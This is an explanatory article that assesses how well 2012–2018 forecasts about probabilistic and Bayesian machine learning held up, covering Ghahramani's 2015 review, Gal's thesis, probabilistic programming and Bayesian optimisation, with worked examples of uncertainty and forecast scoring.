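# Track record of predictions that probabilistic machine learning would become central to AI

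## What probabilistic machine learning is and how a forecast about it can be scored

Probabilistic machine learning is the part of machine learning that uses probability distributions to represent what is unknown, including the model itself. Most of its methods are Bayesian, meaning they start with a distribution over possible models and revise it as data arrive. Between 2012 and 2018, several prominent researchers, including Zoubin Ghahramani of Cambridge in a 2015 review for *Nature*, forecast that such methods would be central to artificial intelligence. The results of those forecasts are relevant to newer plans that use the same ideas, such as Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a system that assigns probabilities to statements about the world and pursues no goals. Judging the forecasts requires some knowledge of the method and a rule for scoring claims made in words rather than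 numbers.

### Learning by weighing models

A machine-learning model has parameters, numbers that training adjusts. In a neural network these are the weights on the connections between units, and there may be billions of them. Ordinary deep learning searches for the one setting that fits the training data best, a point estimate. The Bayesian approach keeps many settings in play and gives each a weight, following a rule that Ghahramani (2015), in *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence*, derives from the two basic laws for adding and multiplying probabilities:

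P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) × P(θ) / P(D)

Here θ is a setting of the parameters and D is the data. P(θ) is the prior, the weight a setting has before any data are observed. P(D | θ) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if that setting were the right one. Dividing their product by P(D) makes the weights add up to one and gives the posterior, P(θ | D), which is the distribution over parameters given the data.

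Suppose a network that reads medical scans has only two possible settings, A and B, each with a prior of 0.5. The training data have probability 0.3 under A and 0.2 under B. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.15 and 0.10, and dividing each by their total, 0.25, gives posterior weights of 0.6 and 0.4. For a new scan, A gives a tumour probability of 0.9 and B gives 0.2. The Bayesian prediction averages the two using the posterior weights, which gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. The point estimate uses only A, which fits the training data better, and gives 0.9.

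That gap is the benefit of the extra work, and it can shrink as data accumulate. With posterior weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the average would be 0.893, and the extra work would hardly be worthwhile. Ghahramani cites the classical result that, for models with a fixed number of parameters and under certain regularity conditions, the posterior converges to a single point as the data set grows.

A real network has millions of weights, each of which can take any value in a continuous range, so the sum over A and B becomes an integral that nobody can compute exactly. A Bayesian neural network has a distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting, and Bayesian deep learning is the field that tries to make such networks practical. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes the main workarounds. Variational inference fits a simple distribution, such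 as a bell curve for each weight, as closely as possible to the true posterior, while sampling methods draw a limited number of settings from the posterior. The quality of the result depends on the approximation and on the prior, which is hard to choose because the weights have no direct interpretation.

### Kinds of uncertainty

A system can output probabilities without representing uncertainty about its own parameters. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of learner. A deterministic learner returns only a label. A probabilistic learner returns a distribution over labels, computed from one fitted model. A Bayesian learner holds a distribution over models, which gives it a spread of predictions for each input. An ordinary image classifier is probabilistic in this sense, as is a language model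 that computes a probability for every possible next word from one fixed set of weights, but neither has a posterior distribution over its parameters.

The difference matters because an answer can be uncertain for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, as with the roll of a die, while epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who can be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can give 20% as a best estimate but have little confidence in it.

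Researchers usually measure the split with entropy, which describes how spread out a distribution is (a fair coin has an entropy of one bit). In the scan example, the averaged prediction of 0.62 has an entropy of 0.96 bits, which is the total uncertainty. A's prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits and B's has 0.72, and their average under the posterior weights, 0.57 bits, is the aleatoric part. The remaining 0.39 bits come from the disagreement between A and B and are the epistemic part. A single network that output 0.62 would also have an entropy of 0.96 bits, but all of it would appear to be aleatoric.

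Researchers disagree about how far this split holds up. Someone who knew a coin's exact physical state could predict a toss better than chance, so the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that more data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, contrary to many introductions. In its counterexample, the answer depends on a hidden fact that the usual stream of data never reveals but that one observation of another kind would settle. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) show that the entropy remainder (the 0.39 bits above) is only an estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove, and can be very inaccurate. They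 would start from the decision at hand and measure uncertainty by the expected loss of the best available action.

Researchers even disagree about what counts as high epistemic uncertainty. Suppose someone believes that a coin has either two heads or two tails, and gives each possibility even odds. The two candidate models disagree completely, but only two remain. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), a position paper, uses a case like this to show that published definitions can rate the same state of belief as maximally or minimally uncertain. When judging old forecasts, it is therefore safer to check what a system computes, and whether it weighs several models or uses one, than to rely on its makers' label for the output.

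A separate property, calibration, means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that claims made at 80% are right 80% of the time. It depends only on the predictive distribution, so a network with a single setting of its weights can be well calibrated while a Bayesian neural network that uses a crude approximation is badly calibrated. Arbel and colleagues list poor calibration among the weaknesses of ordinary deep networks and expect Bayesian ones to do better, which has to be tested by experiment. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being skilful. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

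### What "central" could mean

A forecast that probabilistic methods will be central to AI can be read in at least three ways. On the strict reading, it is true if leading systems infer distributions over models, as in the example with A and B. On the practical reading, it is true if those systems act on uncertainty estimates, wherever the estimates come from. On the loose reading, it is true if developers train the systems to output probabilities.

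Ghahramani has wording that fits each of these senses. In the strict sense, he contrasts his approach with deep networks that "do not overtly represent the uncertainty" in their structure or parameters. In the practical sense, he says he focuses on problems where a decision may depend on the amount of uncertainty. In the loose sense, he calls a neural translation network with 384 million parameters a probabilistic model. Ten years later, Andreas Krause and Jonas Hübotter lean towards the practical sense in their manuscript *Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where they describe taking uncertainty into account when making decisions as a key aspect of intelligence.

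The readings come apart on quite ordinary systems. Consider four versions of the program that reads scans:

| System | Loose | Practical | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network computes probabilities; the clinic sees only the likeliest label | Yes | No | No |
| The same network, plus a rule that sends every case below 80% to a doctor | Yes | Yes | No |
| A Bayesian neural network; the clinic sees only the likeliest label | Yes | No | Yes |
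| A Bayesian neural network with the 80% rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If every leading system were of the kind in the top row, a forecast that probabilistic methods would become central would be right on the loose reading and wrong on the other two. If systems of the kind in the second row were the norm, the forecast would also be right on the practical reading, even though nobody had computed a posterior.

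Being right on the loose reading deserves little credit, however, because neural networks already output probabilities in 2015 and a forecast that they would continue to do so was almost certain to be right. Arb Research, a group whose work Holden Karnofsky discusses in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, graded the difficulty of old predictions on a five-step scale, from things already generally known to prescient claims with no trend to go on. The loose reading belongs on the lowest step. The strict reading was harder to predict because it required the field to change what it was doing.

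### What makes a forecast scorable

A forecast needs a date, a criterion, a scope and a probability before anyone can score it properly. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that most of the old long-range forecasts it examined lacked at least one of these. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 has a date and a criterion, so anyone can check it. A 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 has dates but no criterion, since it gives no level of accuracy that would count as reliable. Another 1964 forecast, of a central data store with "wide access", has an unclear scope. It came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users.

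In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions in a simple format that can be scored. He marked each event "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or not in his lifetime, which he defined as not before 2050. As the years pass, he marks the dates as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. A comparable forecast about probabilistic methods might have given a 70% probability that, by the end of 2025, at least five of the ten best systems on a named public benchmark would average their predictions over a posterior.

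The probability is there so that one can measure how wrong a forecast was. The standard measure for this goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives 0.8 to an event that fails to happen scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64; had it happened, the score would have been (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. (Brier's own version adds up the squares for both outcomes, which doubles these figures and gives a range from 0 to 2.)

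Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes in an 80% chance expects a score of 0.16 from saying 0.8 and a worse one, 0.20, from claiming certainty. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". The score measures skill as well as calibration. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, the actual forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, whereas repeating the true average of 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

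A Brier score can't be calculated without a stated probability, and words are a poor substitute. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent describes a US intelligence estimate of March 1951, for which he was partly responsible, that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". He then asked his colleagues on the board what odds they had had in mind when they agreed to the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. No attack came, so the Brier score would be 0.04 if the phrase meant 20% and 0.64 if it meant 80%. "Will play a central role" is no more exact. Muehlhauser mentions a proposal to infer probabilities from a forecaster's wording, but would want much more validation before relying on it.

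### Four verdicts

What remains for forecasts in words is a verdict, and verdicts depend heavily on who gives them. The futurist Ray Kurzweil counted 102 of 108 of his own predictions as correct; according to *Assessing Kurzweil*, one group of outside assessors found 30% true and 57% false. For another list of his predictions, with a claimed accuracy of 86%, *Futurist predictions* arrived at 7%. Some of that spread is self-interest, but some of it comes from graders who settle the meaning of a forecast only after seeing the outcome. The remedy is to fix the rules beforehand:

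- A *hit* is a forecast whose event happened by its date and across the scope it claimed. Where the author gave no date, the end of 2026 serves as one.
- A *partial hit* came true in a substantial part of that scope but not in all of it, or to a clearly lesser degree than the author described.
- A *miss* did not come true in any substantial part of its scope by the date.
- *Too vague to score* applies where reasonable readings lead to different verdicts and the author's wording gives no ground for preferring one of them.

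The scorer first interprets the forecast from its author's own words. If those words allow several readings, the scorer judges each one separately, and where the verdicts agree, the vagueness doesn't matter, as Muehlhauser also notes. Dates are handled as in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, whose instructions to assessors count a pandemic forecast for "2018" as false or weakly false, but one for "around 2018" as true or weakly true. An exact date is therefore applied strictly, while a phrase such as "within a decade" allows a year or so of leeway.

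## What the forecasts of 2012 to 2018 said

The fullest forecast is the review that Ghahramani published in *Nature* in May 2015. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group (2015), which he led, announced it as part of a special issue on machine intelligence that also carried a review of deep learning. Related claims from 2012 to 2018 appear in a thesis, a survey, a US defence programme, and various talks, workshops and press articles. These claims differ considerably in scope and in how firmly they are stated, and few include a date by which the prediction should come true.

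### Ghahramani's review

Ghahramani argues that much of learning and intelligence relies heavily on carefully representing uncertainty with probabilities. He also makes two general forecasts. He writes in the introduction that "the coming decade promises substantial advances" in AI and machine learning based on the probabilistic framework, and in the paper's last sentence that probabilistic modelling "will continue to play a central role" as AI systems become more powerful.

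The forecast of substantial advances runs to May 2025, or to about the middle of 2026 if "the coming decade" is treated as a round figure. Ghahramani doesn't define how large an advance must be to count as substantial. The forecast of a central role has no date, so the end of 2026 applies. It is also a forecast that this role will continue, because Ghahramani already credits the framework with a central role in AI, robotics, machine learning, cognitive science and data analysis in 2015. A scorer has to decide how central the framework was in 2015.

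The scope of the forecasts is less clear. Ghahramani sets aside pattern-recognition problems with large amounts of available data, such as speech recognition, image classification and predicting words in text. Developers train large language models to predict words in text, so a critic who cites those models as evidence against the review has to account for this exclusion. But the exclusion only limits what the review discusses. Ghahramani doesn't write that probabilistic methods will be unimportant for pattern recognition, and a few pages later he cites GaussianFace, a face-recognition system built on a Bayesian model, as outperforming both humans and deep learning. His last sentence covers AI in general. The forecasts can therefore be read narrowly, as applying only to problems where uncertainty is a "key ingredient", or widely, as applying to AI in general, and a scorer should judge both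 readings.

The narrow reading can become circular. Ghahramani writes that a problem calls for a probabilistic approach if uncertainty plays a central role in it. If a system without a posterior does well at a task, a defender of the forecast can always answer that uncertainty wasn't central to that task. Judging the forecast by the problems Ghahramani himself lists, which are data compression, optimisation, decision making, scientific model discovery and personalisation, avoids this.

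Ghahramani's reasons for expecting so much of probabilistic methods are partly philosophical. One is the Dutch book argument, which shows that a system whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose it gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance. It would then pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, and lose 20p whatever the weather. Such arguments describe an ideally rational system but don't show whether anyone can build one that runs with a reasonable amount of computation. Ghahramani calls efficient computation the central challenge in the field, though he considers probabilistic methods already competitive on data sets with millions of points.

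He also answers the objection that uncertainty stops mattering once there is enough data. Some Bayesian models grow more complex as data arrive, so they should always have more to learn. Many large data sets are also collections of small ones. A hospital may hold millions of records but only a handful for any one patient, so he thinks personalised medicine needs a separate model for each person, with its own uncertainty.

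The claims about his five research areas are more specific:

| Area | What the method does | Ghahramani's wording | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic programming | A programmer writes a simulator of the data, and an inference engine works back from real data to likely causes | "could prove revolutionary"; automatic inference "will massively accelerate the deployment of machine learning systems" | Part hedged, part firm |
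| Bayesian optimisation | Looks for the best setting of an expensive process by modelling what is still unknown about it | The "current best-performing" methods are Bayesian | Statement about 2015 |
| Data compression | Gives short codes to likely data, so that better probabilities make smaller files | "Future advances in compression will come with advances in probabilistic machine learning" | Firm forecast |
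| Automatic model discovery | Searches for a model that explains a data set and describes it in plain English | "may ultimately result in AI systems for data science" | Hedged forecast |
| Hierarchical modelling | Links many small models, one per person or group, so that each can borrow from the others | "it becomes necessary to build a model for each person" | Claim of necessity |

None of these has a date, and only the claims about faster deployment and about compression contain a plain "will".

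The review is a better source than Ghahramani's talks for what he expected to happen. In the abstract for *Probabilistic Machine Learning*, his Posner Lecture at NIPS (a leading machine-learning conference, now NeurIPS), Ghahramani (2015) calls probabilistic modelling "one of the principal approaches" to designing learning algorithms and lists research frontiers, but makes no prediction. He used the same title and nearly the same abstract for his Strachey Lecture at Oxford (Ghahramani, 2017). His summary for an industry talk a year later, *Deep dive into probabilistic machine learning* (2018), adds Bayesian deep learning to the current research topics.

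### Gal's thesis and Bayesian deep learning

Yarin Gal's 2016 Cambridge thesis takes up the deep networks that Ghahramani had set aside. Its opening chapter, *The Importance of Knowing What We Don't Know*, gives the example of a user who uploads a photo of a cat to a website that identifies dog breeds. The network was not trained on cats, and Gal would like it to warn the user that the picture is far from anything in its training data. He then turns to systems whose mistakes could do serious harm, such as programs that read MRI scans, steer cars or control a nuclear power plant. In some of these cases, he writes, relying on model uncertainty "might be key to preventing unintended behaviour". He hedges the claim with "some" and "might" and gives no date. He also limits it to models that learn from labelled examples and sets aside agents that exploit flaws in their rewards, which leaves out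 a large part of what others mean by AI safety.

Gal acknowledges that earlier Bayesian neural networks "haven't really caught-on", and suggests that they were impractical because they often had many more parameters to train and forced engineers to replace models that already worked. His remedy, Monte Carlo dropout, gets uncertainty estimates "for free" from networks already trained with dropout. This implies a forecast that practitioners would use uncertainty estimates once these took little computation and effort. Gal doesn't put it that way, but it is hard to see why else practicality would be his main goal.

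In the closing chapter, *Future Research*, Gal argues that many deep learning systems already "perform approximate Bayesian inference", because almost all modern models used dropout or something like it. Anyone who accepts that argument could say that the strict reading of "central" was true in 2016 and would remain true for as long as engineers kept using dropout. Gal is more modest about the future. He proposes hybrids of deep networks and interpretable Bayesian models, which might reveal the linguistic principles behind a language model's predictions, and he ends by hoping that his framework will found "a new and exciting field of study". His slides for a later talk, *Bayesian Deep Learning*, list among the "work to come" active learning in medicine, where a model picks out the images that an expert should label next. He gives no dates in either the chapter or the slides.

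The new field had a workshop at NIPS by the end of 2016. Its announcement, *Bayesian Deep Learning* (2016), says that most deep learning models cannot represent their uncertainty and that "This has started to change". It adds that researchers developed Bayesian neural networks in the 1990s but forgot them when the tools failed to cope with big data. The NIPS announcement for 2018 lists the two previous workshops, and the 2019 text, hosted by SlidesLive (2019), still includes the sentence "This has started to change". The repetition is weak evidence about progress because organisers reuse old text for convenience, but it does show that the sentence commits them to little.

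In *Towards Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wang and Yeung (2016) use the term "Bayesian deep learning" in a different sense. They want to combine neural networks with probabilistic graphical models, which represent the probabilistic dependencies between variables such as diseases and symptoms. In their example, a doctor has to see and hear, but "it is the thinking part that defines a doctor". They assign the seeing and hearing to deep learning and the thinking to a graphical model. A neural network might find a dark spot on a scan and pass this finding, with its uncertainty, to the graphical model, which would infer the likely disease from the finding and the other symptoms. This inference would also help determine whether the spot is a tumour.

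Wang and Yeung justify the division of labour by comparing graphical models with deep learning. They write that graphical models are "still more powerful and flexible" for inference above the level of perception, and that causal inference, logical deduction and handling uncertainty are "apparently beyond the capability of conventional deep learning methods". This comparison applies to 2016, but it is a reason to build hybrids only if it continues to hold, which readers can check by looking at what the best reasoning systems of a later year contain. Wang and Yeung also explicitly forecast "an increasing number of other applications", including active learning and reinforcement learning, and methods that scale better. These forecasts are safer because even slow growth would make them right.

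### Programmes, textbooks and the press

The forecasts with the nearest deadlines were about probabilistic programming. DARPA (2013), the US defence research agency, launched a three-phase programme for it in March 2013, to run for 46 months and end in 2017. Kathleen Fisher, the programme's manager, compared its aim with what high-level programming languages had done for software fifty years earlier. She hoped that many more people would be able to build machine-learning applications and that the applications would need less data. In *Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning*, the agency wrote that, "If successful", the programme "could help revolutionize" areas such as natural language processing and cybersecurity. Its objectives included shorter code, lower development costs and less need for expertise. Neither statement gives a figure for any of these.

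A month later, Beau Cronin, who had co-founded a startup in the area, published the most explicit timetable in *What is probabilistic programming?* (Cronin, 2013). He expected probabilistic programming to change data science first. Programmers would then use it to combine tables, text, maps and sound in one model, and finally, he wrote, it "will push well into territory that is universally recognized as artificial intelligence". He thought the whole process would take years, but he expected "real progress over the next three to four years", which means by 2017. He made the forecast conditional on faster inference engines and half-jokingly called it "one sample from the predictive distribution". None of the other researchers came closer to attaching a probability to a forecast, although nearly all of them recommend stating uncertainty that way. By 2014 the organisers of a NIPS workshop on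 probabilistic programming were reporting "significant adoption in real-world applications".

Kevin Murphy's textbook *Machine Learning* (2012) is subtitled "A Probabilistic Perspective" and has a section headed "Why isn't everyone a Bayesian?". Its catalogue entry describes a "unified, probabilistic approach", which is a way of teaching the subject, not a forecast of which methods will win. In the preface to its successor, *Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2021), Murphy remarks that the deep learning revolution is also generally thought to have begun in 2012. He covers the new methods through the same "unifying lens" as the old ones and keeps the section on why not everyone is a Bayesian. Because the approach suited both books, its popularity with readers is not evidence for or against a forecast.

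Journalists were bolder in their headlines than in their text. WIRED's 2017 headline *AI Is About to Learn More Like Humans*, which continues "with a Little Uncertainty", implies that the change would come soon. In January 2018 Low (2018) reposted an article whose writer thinks that adding uncertainty "may prove vitally important" as AI enters critical uses. In it, Dustin Tran of Google warns that a self-driving car can make a fatal error if it has no measure of its own uncertainty. Other articles mostly describe the advantages of probabilistic methods. In the University of Cambridge's *The uncertain unicycle that taught itself*, a researcher praises a Bayesian system for learning from less data without forgetting what it had learned. In MIT Technology Review's *How uncertainty could help a machine hold a more eloquent conversation*, the founder of the startup Gamalon makes a similar case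 for its conversational software.

### Did anyone call Bayesian methods indispensable?

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, write that model uncertainty "is indispensable for the deep learning practitioner", and a page later that it is "indispensable for classification tasks". Both statements are in the present tense and are about a quantity, model uncertainty, although Gal and Ghahramani do recommend Bayesian probability theory as the principled way to obtain it. The uses they describe are modest, such as a post office that sorts letters by machine and passes doubtful zip codes to a person. When they introduce their classification experiment, on a standard set of handwritten digits, they repeat the claim in almost the same words but with "important" in place of "indispensable".

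Ordinary output probabilities would not satisfy Gal and Ghahramani. Many networks end with a step called softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Gal and Ghahramani sketch a case in which softmax gives a class a probability of 1 for an input far from the training data. In their view, practitioners are wrong to read that number as the model's confidence. Their claim therefore goes beyond the loose reading of "central", under which any system that outputs probabilities would count.

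The closest thing to a claim that AI needs Bayesian methods comes from Alex Kendall, a computer-vision researcher and co-author of Gal's. In the slides of a 2017 talk, *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, he concludes that "we need Bayesian deep learning for safe autonomous vehicles". The full title of his blog post *Deep Learning Is Not Good Enough* extends the need to "Safe AI". The peer-reviewed paper with the same title as the talk, by Rowan McAllister, Gal, Kendall and others (2017), is milder. According to its abstract, safety "can be improved" by measuring the uncertainty of each component and passing it along to the next.

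None of these texts contains the forecast that Bayesian methods would become indispensable to AI as a whole. That forecast combines Ghahramani's "central role", which is about the future of AI in general, with the stronger word "indispensable", which comes from a narrower claim about the present. Only Kendall says that a method is necessary, and only for safety. His claim implies that nobody will build a safe autonomous vehicle without Bayesian deep learning, a prediction that could be tested once people agreed on a standard of safety.

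### The claims side by side

| Source | Wording | Date | Horizon | Scope | What a scorer still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | hopes to "decisively reduce the current barriers" | March 2013 | 2017 | Building machine-learning applications | A measure of the barriers |
| Cronin | "real progress over the next three to four years" | April 2013 | 2017 | Probabilistic programming | A level of progress |
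| Cronin | "will push well into territory" recognised as AI | April 2013 | "years" | Probabilistic programming | A date, and a test for having entered AI |
| Ghahramani | "the coming decade promises substantial advances" | May 2015 | 2025, with leeway | Advances based on the probabilistic framework | A level for "substantial" |
| Ghahramani | "will continue to play a central role" | May 2015 | None | AI in general, or only problems where uncertainty is key | A sense of "central" |
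| Gal and Ghahramani | "indispensable" | June 2015 | Present tense | Deep learning practice, classification | A comparison with doing without |
| Gal, opening chapter | "might be key to preventing unintended behaviour" | 2016 | None | Some safety-critical uses | Which uses, and how many |
| Gal, closing chapter | hopes for "a new and exciting field of study" | 2016 | None | Research | A size for the field |
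| Wang and Yeung | "still more powerful and flexible" | 2016 | Present tense | Inference above perception | A set of tasks |
| Wang and Yeung | "an increasing number of other applications" | 2016 | "the future" | Tasks that mix perception and inference | A rate of growth |
| NIPS workshop | "This has started to change" | 2016 | None | Networks that represent uncertainty | A share of networks |
| WIRED | "About to Learn More Like Humans" | 2017 | Soon | AI in general | Almost everything |
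| Kendall | "we need Bayesian deep learning" | 2017 | None | Safe autonomous vehicles | A threshold for "safe" |
| Low | "may prove vitally important" | January 2018 | None | AI in critical uses | A meaning for "may" |

### Who is in the sample

The sample starts with Ghahramani's review and lecture, Gal's thesis, and Wang and Yeung's survey, all prominent arguments for Bayesian methods. The rest are texts from 2012 to 2018 that seemed likely to contain dated claims about the same methods. The sample is not random, so the proportion of correct predictions in it would mean little.

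The forecasts come from a small circle of people. Ghahramani co-wrote the dropout paper with Gal, Gal co-wrote the vehicle paper with Kendall, and the Cambridge feature and the article that Low reposted both quote Ghahramani. DARPA's programme connects several more forecasts. Ghahramani thanks it for funding, along with Google and Microsoft, and cites it as a sign that others had noticed the potential of probabilistic programming. Cronin was responding to its launch, and the 2014 workshop particularly emphasised its results. So the fourteen rows of the table probably represent four or five independent opinions.

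Nearly all the forecasters had also chosen to work on these methods, and they wrote in genres that reward enthusiasm, such as funding announcements, workshop calls and theses. Researchers who expected little from Bayesian methods had less reason to publish a forecast about them. Ghahramani mentions a "controversy" over how important it is to represent uncertainty fully, but this sample includes no forecasts from the other side. It can therefore show how the advocates' expectations turned out, but not how well the field as a whole predicted.

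Hindsight adds another bias, because people are more likely to look up an old forecast if they suspect it failed. That would make the record look worse than it was. The forecasts' vague wording has the opposite effect, since a claim that rules out very little is hard to get wrong.

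## How the five research areas of the 2015 review turned out

By the end of 2026, people had achieved roughly what Ghahramani hoped for in most of the five research areas in his review. They usually did it with neural networks that have a single setting of their weights, rather than the Bayesian models he had expected. Bayesian optimisation is the clearest exception.

A forecast about a research area often makes two claims, one about a goal and one about the method that will reach it. Someone who forecast in 1910 that airships would one day carry millions of passengers a year across the Atlantic would have been right about the passengers but wrong about the airships. We can separate the two claims by asking whether the result would still exist if nobody had worked on the method after 2015. The distinction affects the score because Ghahramani forecast advances "based on the probabilistic framework",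 so an advance based on something else doesn't count towards his forecast, even if it is exactly the advance he wanted.

The verdicts below are as of the end of 2026, and a prediction that was right on the loose reading counts for little. Probabilistic programming has two rows because its record in science differs greatly from its record in AI.

| Area | Claim in a form that can be checked | Loose | Practical | Strict | What reached the goal |
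|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic programming, in AI | Automatic inference greatly speeds up the deployment of machine-learning systems | Hit | Miss | Miss | Software for training neural networks |
| Probabilistic programming, in science | Inference engines transform scientific modelling | Partial hit | Partial hit | Partial hit | The forecast method, to a lesser degree |
| Bayesian optimisation | The best methods for improving an expensive process model what is unknown about it | Hit | Hit | Partial hit | Largely the forecast method |
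| Compression | The smallest files come from better probabilistic models | Hit | Hit | Miss | Language models with fixed weights |
| Automatic model discovery | AI systems analyse data and explain the results in plain English | Hit | Partial hit | Miss | Language-model agents |
| Personalisation | Personal predictions need a linked model, with its own uncertainty, for each person | Hit | Partial hit | Miss | Large neural networks shared by all users |

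### Probabilistic programming

Suppose a doctor writes a program that picks an infection rate for a hospital ward, either 10% or 30% with equal probability, and then simulates ten patients. In the real ward, three patients out of ten are infected. The simplest inference engine runs the program a thousand times and keeps only the runs with exactly three infections. It keeps about 29 of the 500 runs at the lower rate and about 133 of the 500 at the higher one, so it gives the 30% rate a probability of 133/162, or 82%, without the doctor having to derive a formula. Ghahramani calls such engines universal because the same one would also work on a simulator of gene expression or road traffic.

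This crude method fails on real problems because almost no run will match a data set with thousands of measurements. A practical engine has to search for good explanations of the data. The most successful search method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, uses the slope of the posterior to make long jumps to other plausible settings. Štrumbelj, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues explain in *Past, Present, and Future of Software for Bayesian Inference* that the method works only on smooth models, so users of the language Stan have to remove any discrete parameter by summing over its values themselves. Languages that accept any program have no comparably fast general method. Ghahramani described this trade-off in 2015 and noted that much recent work was going into faster inference for the general languages.

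DARPA's programme funded some of that work. One contractor, Charles River Analytics, reported an award of more than $5.7 million over 46 months. DARPA now marks the programme as complete without listing any results, so the best evidence comes from contractors' reports. Stanford University's *Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2019) is the final report on a project that ran from November 2013 to August 2018. The Stanford team released the language WebPPL and found ways to make inference much faster. One method stores the results of earlier function calls, so the engine doesn't have to rerun the whole program after every small change. On several common models, this cut the time per step by a factor of 20 to 100. With Uber's AI laboratory, the team then built Pyro, a language that runs on the neural-network library PyTorch.

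These are real achievements, but they fall well short of the programme's aims. DARPA wanted to free people from having to be experts in machine learning. In its final report, Stanford University still describes non-experts building systems for language and vision as something the field "holds the promise of", and names flexible data analysis as one of the most useful applications so far. A contractor has an incentive to present its results favourably, so this wording suggests that the aim had not been met. Cronin predicted in 2013 that there would be "real progress" by 2017 and that probabilistic programming would push well into AI. The first prediction is too vague to score, though Pyro and WebPPL might count as progress, and the second has not come true.

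Probabilistic programming has done better in statistics and the sciences. Štrumbelj and colleagues call Stan by far the most popular general-purpose software for Bayesian inference. *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (2026) describes it as perhaps the most common probabilistic programming language in Bayesian causal inference, and *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026) teaches biologists to use it. Stan was still the reference implementation for most users in September 2026, according to *Sampling the Funnel* (2026), a survey of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The universal languages, which Ghahramani thought could represent any computable distribution, have had less success. Štrumbelj and colleagues write that, from a practising statistician's point of view, they are "still more an object of research than of general practical use".

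Download counts give a rough idea of scale. *The Curious Case of the Default Settings* (Andersen, Bersson and Broderick, 2026) lists 9.4 million downloads of Stan's main Python interface in the 30 days to October 2025, against 0.93 million for PyMC and 0.56 million for Pyro. Downloads of Stan's Python interfaces, of PyMC and of Pyro had all roughly doubled from the 2022 monthly averages given by Štrumbelj and colleagues. But PyTorch had 86.8 million downloads in 30 days around June 2026, according to pepy.tech's *torch* page, more than ninety times the PyMC figure. All these counts include automated downloads, and the Stan figure also overstates how many people write probabilistic programs, because most Stan users work through simpler packages such as Prophet, a forecasting tool.

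Automation has not removed the need for expertise either. Andersen and colleagues tested the default settings for variational inference in three popular packages on a one-dimensional problem with a known exact answer. PyMC's estimate of the posterior's standard deviation stayed about 5% off for millions of steps. Google's TensorFlow Probability could return nonsense without warning on models with restricted parameters, such as a variance, which has to be positive. Small changes to the settings fixed PyMC's bias, but a user would first have to know that something was wrong.

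A different kind of automation, automatic differentiation, sped up the deployment of machine learning. It computes the derivatives that an engineer needs to train a neural network. Ghahramani mentions one tool that does this, Theano, in passing, and counts it as an exception because it isn't itself a probabilistic programming language. PyTorch and similar tools do the same job, so an engineer can change a network without redoing any mathematics by hand. Ghahramani expected this benefit from inference engines. Štrumbelj and colleagues credit automatic differentiation with helping probabilistic inference too, by making Hamiltonian Monte Carlo usable in general software twenty years after its main ideas were known. Automating the mathematics did speed up deployment, as Ghahramani predicted, but the mathematics was differentiation rather than inference. Under the loose reading, this counts as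 a hit because the resulting networks output probabilities, but Ghahramani would probably not have accepted that reading, since he sets Theano apart.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is for problems in which every trial is expensive, such as a week of laboratory work or thousands of games of Go. It fits a cheap statistical model, the surrogate, to the results so far. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. For every untried setting it gives a predicted result and an uncertainty, which grows with the distance from the settings already tried. An acquisition function then decides what to try next. A common choice is the expected improvement,

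EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f\*, 0)]

where f(x) is the unknown result at setting x, f\* is the best result so far, and E is the average over the surrogate's uncertainty.

Suppose the best setting so far wins 60% of games. The surrogate predicts with certainty that setting A would win 61%, and it gives setting B equal chances of winning 50% or 68%, an average of 59%. A's expected improvement is 1 percentage point. B's is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4 points. The 50% result counts as zero improvement because it would use up only one trial, and the 60% setting would still be available. The method therefore tries B, although A has the higher average prediction. It then updates the surrogate with the result and chooses again.

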